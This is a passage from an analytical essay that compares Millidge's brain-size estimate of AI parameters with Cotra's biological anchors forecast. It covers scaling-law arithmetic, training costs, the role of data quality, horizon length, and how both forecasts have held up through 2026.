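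The post applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Tesla's in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. A human driver's brain has over a thousand times as many synapses, and according to the post, billions of miles of data have to compensate for the smaller model.

Byrnes agreed that it's unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving company's data, since the teenager also has years of other experience. But he said no known algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours, and that companies would already have used one if it existed. Millidge gave a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person. The model would need over a thousand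 times the memory of Tesla's computer.

Byrnes's test is fairer than the usual comparisons because it first gives the machine a lifetime of experience. Patel makes the related point that even after a language model has finished its general training, developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, while a well-educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. The LessWrong post replies in effect that trained models can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in their input. This is efficient, but the model's parameters don't change, so it has to learn the notation again in the next conversation.

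Gwern suggests how surplus parameters could matter more than Patel's calculation allows. Ordinary training may lead networks to rely on memorised facts and shortcuts, because these reduce the error fastest. A network with far more parameters than its data seems to require, trained with repeated bursts of very large steps, might move past those solutions and find simpler rules that generalise. In a similar effect that researchers call grokking, a small network memorises the answers to a set of arithmetic problems and then, after much more training, starts to get new problems right.

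Gwern would test this with a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. If it worked, the brain's surplus parameters would be the reason it learns so much from each example, which would combine Millidge's two explanations. The proposal might also explain why people forget most of what they read. Patel's calculation doesn't rule this out, because the Chinchilla formula describes ordinary training. But Gwern calls the proposal speculative and knows of almost no research on language models that large.

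### What a brain-sized network would cost

Millidge estimated that training a network equivalent to the brain would cost $100 million to $1 billion in 2022, assuming the same cost per parameter as GPT-3. Epoch AI puts GPT-3's training cost at about $2 million in 2023 dollars, or $11 per million parameters. At that rate, 10 to 30 trillion parameters would cost $110 to $340 million. An often-quoted estimate from 2020 put GPT-3's cost at $4.6 million, which would give $260 to $790 million. Both results fall within Millidge's range.

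The hidden assumption is that the amount of data stays fixed. Cost rises in proportion to parameters only if the larger network reads no more text than GPT-3 did. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, training 20 trillion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes

6 × (2 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This would be a very poor use of the money. The network would be trained on one token for every 67 parameters, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. By the Chinchilla formula, the network's penalties would add up to 0.26, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 0.25, even though it would be nearly 300 times as large. The formula may not hold that far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, but Millidge's price clearly doesn't include the data needed to make the extra parameters worthwhile.

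Compute-optimal training would take 400 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹³) × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is about 1,300 times as much compute. Because the data now grows with the parameters, compute rises with the square of the parameter count. Millidge's range of 10 to 30 trillion parameters would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a ninefold difference.

If the network could instead learn as efficiently as a person, 14 billion tokens would be more than enough. The table shows how much the cost of a network with 20 trillion parameters depends on the amount of training data. It uses the prices per FLOP for GPT-3 and Grok 4, both calculated from Epoch AI's figures. Grok 4 is a 2025 model from xAI that cost about $500 million to train.

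| Amount of text | Tokens | Training FLOP | Cost at GPT-3's price | Cost at Grok 4's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reading ceiling | 14 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $11 million | $1.7 million |
| Same as GPT-3 | 300 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $230 million | $36 million |
| Compute-optimal | 400 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | $310 billion | $48 billion |

Uncertainty about data therefore changes the cost by a factor of almost 30,000, far more than the uncertainty in Millidge's parameter count. The training run in the top row would take less compute than PaLM's, but nobody knows how to train a network to learn that much from so little data.

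Developers have already passed the compute in the middle row. Epoch AI estimates that training Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 14 times the compute that Millidge's price is based on, but about a hundredth of what compute-optimal training would need.

Developers often don't publish these figures, so newer models may have used more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold. Text may be harder to find than compute. The largest collection the LessWrong post lists for an open model has 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of what a compute-optimal network of this size would need.

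### Better data and smaller models

More data and compute do not guarantee a better model. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

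Millidge now gives the content of the data more importance than in the essay, and argued in a 2025 post that scaling laws are mainly a property of the data. A large collection of text contains a few strong patterns that explain most of it, and increasingly many weaker ones that each explain less. Networks learn the strong patterns fastest. A network ten times as large can learn about ten times as many patterns, but the additional ones are weaker, so each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by less. Any sufficiently flexible network should therefore follow a power law on natural text, although its design still affects the exact numbers.

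This would explain why small new models can beat much larger old ones. Advanced mathematics is a much weaker pattern in ordinary web text than forum slang or celebrity gossip, so a network must be very large before it learns much mathematics. If developers fill the training data with mathematics and code, even a small network learns them early. Millidge's example is Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having almost the same design. In 2026 Millidge added that nobody trains language models on web text in the Chinchilla style any more.

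Millidge based these claims on experience, not measurements, but proposed testing them by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and others later did this with small models, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and designs and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better designs. They cautioned that large models may gain less from carefully chosen data.

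Small experiments can also miss design improvements that matter more at larger scales. An opinion article in Epoch AI's newsletter reports that transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older type of network, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its author considers Millidge's argument the best case for data as the main cause of progress, but thinks both data and scale matter and isn't sure that either explains all of it.

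Parameter count has become a much worse guide to ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, has about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and used a similar amount of training compute, but it scores substantially higher on the MMLU exam questions. Comparing sizes is therefore informative mainly between networks with similar data and training methods, and a brain and a language model share neither.

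This further weakens the essay's case for counting one synapse as one parameter, which relies on the match between PaLM and the brain's language regions. If a better-trained model with 20 billion parameters could perform as well as PaLM, the same reasoning would give 20 to 35 synapses per parameter, even though the brain had not changed.

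## What the estimate implies for timelines, compared with Cotra's biological anchors

### What Millidge concluded

Millidge thought a brain-sized network was far beyond the systems of 2022. But he considered it "highly plausible" that machine learning could grow by a few more orders of magnitude in the next decade if progress and investment continued at the pace of the previous one. Developers would still have to settle some details of architecture, and would probably need methods that learn from less data. Millidge saw no fundamental obstacle and therefore had "pretty short timelines", but gave no year or probability.

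Millidge came closer to giving a date in a later comment, expecting brain-scale systems to be common within a decade and probably sooner, which points to the early 2030s. Millidge also put GPT-4 within about one order of magnitude of the brain's effective parameter count, give or take one or two more. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so Millidge was guessing about the model as well as the brain.

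### What animal brains suggest about scaling

A forecast like this needs some reason to think that growth keeps bringing gains at human size and beyond, and Millidge found one in comparisons between species. Animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, although nobody can fit an exact scaling law because there is no common test for all species. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons and need disproportionately more glial cells, which support the neurons, so extra brain volume adds fewer and fewer neurons. In primates, though, neurons and glial cells increase in step and neuron density stays roughly constant, which may be why people are more intelligent than elephants and whales, whose brains are bigger.

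The human brain has about as many neurons as the primate pattern predicts for its size. Since it looks like an ordinary primate brain scaled up, Millidge saw no reason for the trend to stop at human size. Practical constraints seem to limit the brain's size, mainly its energy use (about 25% of the body's total, by Millidge's figure) and perhaps cooling and the width of the birth canal.

Millidge also used the energy budget to argue for diminishing returns. Our ancestors could presumably have used 50% of their energy on the brain if more intelligence had been valuable enough. They didn't, so at 25% a little more brain was probably about as useful as a little more muscle. Scaling laws for neural networks also show diminishing returns, so Millidge doubted that AI would improve itself explosively, with each gain in intelligence making the next one easier. The energy argument supports this only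 weakly, because it concerns how much intelligence helped survival in the ancestral environment, as Millidge acknowledged, rather than how much ability another billion neurons would add.

In September 2022 Millidge raised a puzzle that further weakens the case for diminishing returns. Doubling a language model's parameters lowers its loss by only about 5%, and healthy human brains have neuron counts that differ less than twofold. People should therefore be almost equally able, yet some make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

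Millidge leaned towards a mixture of two explanations. The first is that a tiny improvement in loss may make many new tasks solvable at once, so the number of solvable tasks could grow in proportion to parameters even while the loss barely falls. The second is that harmful mutations may add noise to the brain's signals and keep people from doing all that a brain of their size could. A network of the same size without the noise would then be better than any human, which Millidge noted would shorten timelines based on biological anchors. Both explanations make rapid progress past human level more likely than one would expect from the loss curves.

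### How Cotra gets from the brain to training compute

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had attempted a much more explicit forecast two years earlier. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much. Transformative AI here means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

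Cotra started with the brain's processing speed, which her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had studied. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). One is to multiply the number of signals passed between neurons each second by the computation needed to handle each one. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If handling one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Another is to take a brain region whose job machines can already do and scale up from there. Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central figure.

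In the Open Philanthropy version of the report, Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

Cotra assumed that human engineers would do somewhat worse than nature, and raised the figure tenfold to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. To convert this into a number of parameters, she noted that typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each output. Matching the speed of human speech and reactions would take 0.1 to 10 outputs a second. Dividing 10¹⁶ by the product of these two ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters, and she centred her range on 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion. That is 10 to 30 times Millidge's estimate, though close to the higher count of the brain's synapses.

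### Horizon length

Cotra was least sure of the input called horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system helped. A language model predicting text gets feedback after every token, while a system learning to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra measures horizons in subjective seconds, each the amount of data a person takes in during one second.

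Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how quickly people learn new skills. She thought transformative AI would need the same ability, and that ordinary training was too inefficient to produce it directly. Developers might have to train a system to become a good learner, as evolution did with animals. Evolution selected changes based on their effects over whole generations, so this kind of training might need feedback over months or years.

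There are ways around this. People can reward steps that are likely to help later or split long tasks into short ones, and habits learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat people at games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

Cotra could not determine how these effects would balance out. In one simple model, some fraction of the training goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

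The horizon then enters a formula for training compute:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the network's FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds and P is the number of parameters. The numbers 1,700 and 0.8 come from Cotra's example estimate of the compute needed to learn video games. With 300 trillion parameters, the last two factors give 6.5 × 10¹⁴ pieces of experience, about two per parameter. Multiplying by an F of 10¹⁶ gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of horizon, so a horizon of nine hours needs about a thousand times as much compute as one of 30 seconds. Cotra used ranges for the inputs instead of single values, and her medians are about 2 to 20 times lower than this multiplication gives.

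### The six anchors

Cotra split the brain-sized network into three cases by horizon length and added three other anchors.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
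| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

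These are the figures in Cotra's report. Some later summaries swap the weights for short and long horizons or give 10⁴⁵ FLOP for evolution.

The lifetime anchor, the simplest, starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs if it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because models already needed far more experience than a person gets. She then ruled out or gave less probability to amounts of compute that companies could easily have paid for in 2020, since no company had built transformative AI. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

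For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. A population of 10²¹ such creatures, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor treats the genome's 750 million bytes as the parameters that evolution had to find. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything that compact, but thought the genome might indicate how much a system must learn over long horizons.

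### From compute to years

Cotra used three trends to turn these amounts into dates. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, as Hadshar (2023) reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

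Together these trends multiply effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data, by about 2.4 a year. In Cotra's spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. Growing 2.4 times a year, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in about 21 years, in the mid-2040s. The full model gives later dates because it also includes the anchors that require more compute and the cap on spending. According to Epoch AI, it gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

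Cotra rounded her median to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), the post that introduced the report, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". On 2 August 2022 she moved the median to 2040. Millidge's essay is dated four days later.

### Why the two forecasts differ

Millidge counts parameters and Cotra counts training compute, but the Chinchilla rule converts parameter counts into compute. Training Millidge's 20 trillion parameters compute-optimally would take 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Cotra's 300 trillion would take 1.1 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is almost exactly her median for short horizons, although she wrote two years before Chinchilla. Her larger network therefore raises the compute requirement by a factor of about 225. Moving from a short to a medium horizon raises it by another factor of about 3,000.

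At Cotra's rate of growth, the larger network delays the date by about six years and the longer horizon delays it by about nine. Horizon length therefore matters more than brain size, but Millidge's essay has no equivalent of it. The essay compares only sizes and leaves open what kind of training would produce general intelligence.

Millidge and Cotra also judged the efficiency of AI differently. Millidge relied on the match between PaLM and the brain's language regions, while Cotra drew partly on comparisons between human technology and its natural counterparts. Dialysis machines, for example, use about a thousand times as much energy as kidneys for the same work, but solar panels capture energy better than leaves do. Her estimate implied that the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she did not think the evidence obviously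 contradicted this.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have produced much the same result 20 years earlier or later. This is a serious problem for an adjustment meant to describe the algorithms of a particular year. Millidge's comparison has the opposite weakness, since its result changes whenever training improves.

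Cotra assumed that data requirements would keep rising with model size, as they had for existing models. Millidge's cost estimate holds the amount of text fixed, so it leaves out most of what makes Cotra's training runs expensive.

Cotra treated uncertainty more carefully than Millidge. Her anchors spanned 13 orders of magnitude, and she assigned a 10% chance that all of them were too low. Millidge gave only a margin of one to two orders of magnitude on the size of the brain, and none on the timeline. But Cotra used single values for price and algorithm trends, and Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued in 2022 that this made her model overconfident.

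### How Cotra's forecast has held up

Cotra predicted the growth of training runs well. She expected the largest run of 2025 to use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ that year, at roughly half the price she expected. Forecasters with good track records on other subjects did much worse. Hadshar reports that in 2022 a group of them expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which developers had already passed by 2023. Using that group's forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model would have given a median date of about 2090.

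Cotra's main mistake was about algorithms, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She assumed they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they actually became about 3 times as efficient. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate than the study found because she expected progress on a broad goal to be harder than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on difficult tasks, where more remains to be discovered. Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

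Alexander estimates that effective compute actually grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, forecast 3.6. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 imply only about 2.4, so her error may have been larger than Alexander suggests. John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was basically sound, but the 2030 date matches current expectations rather than an observed event. Fast growth also makes the anchors matter much less. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, a thousandfold error in the compute required shifts the date by only about three years. A plausible date from the corrected model is therefore little evidence that Cotra chose the right anchors.

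Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had rejected the whole approach in 2021. He did not trust the anchors, and expected a change in methods that would make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such change has happened, though Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050. According to a February 2026 rebuttal on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's objection still stands. Rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of two or so, but averaging several anchors doesn't help if the way of choosing them has no connection to reality. Including nematodes was a warning sign, since their computation has no obvious bearing on how human intelligence arose.

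Another example in the rebuttal of the kind of change Yudkowsky meant is test-time compute, which lets a model reason at length before answering. One commenter replied that it gave about two years of progress almost for free, but soon becomes too expensive to replace growth in training. The commenter seems to be fairly describing a large improvement within the existing approach. The objection to the anchors is stronger, because nobody has shown that any of them predicts what a network needs.

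Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends a more modest use of the model. Training a giant network with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit. The forecast has held up better as an upper limit than as a best guess.

### How Millidge's forecast has held up

Horizon length has so far been less of an obstacle than Cotra feared. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that models could do many tasks that take people hours and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. By the end of the year, they often finished software tasks of a day or more. He concludes that short horizons were not enough, because models have passed that point without becoming generally intelligent. But the length of a task differs from the horizon used in training. Models get most of their knowledge from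 predicting the next token, and much of it carries over to long tasks, which favours Cotra's short-horizon case. Developers also train models on longer tasks directly, so it's hard to say how much would carry over without that training.

This supports Millidge's forecast, which ignored horizons altogether. The scaling he expected has also happened, at least in compute. Grok 4 used about 200 times as much compute as PaLM, an increase of more than two orders of magnitude in three years. Published parameter counts have grown much less. Kimi K3 is only about five times the size of PaLM, and even the rumoured size of Claude Mythos, 10 trillion parameters, would only reach the bottom of Millidge's range for the brain. The essay's "few more OOMs" could refer to compute or parameters, and whether the expected scaling has happened depends on which he meant.

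Millidge was right that no fundamental obstacle would stop progress over the next four years. But models became much more capable while still smaller than the estimated brain, largely through better data and training, so their success doesn't confirm that capability depends on matching the brain's size. Millidge never specified which abilities would count as general intelligence, or whether a brain-sized network would be enough to produce it. A "pretty short" timeline could mean five years or twenty, so nothing that happened by late 2026 could have proved it wrong. Millidge's later prediction that brain-scale systems will be common within a decade is easier to test, if developers publish their models' sizes.
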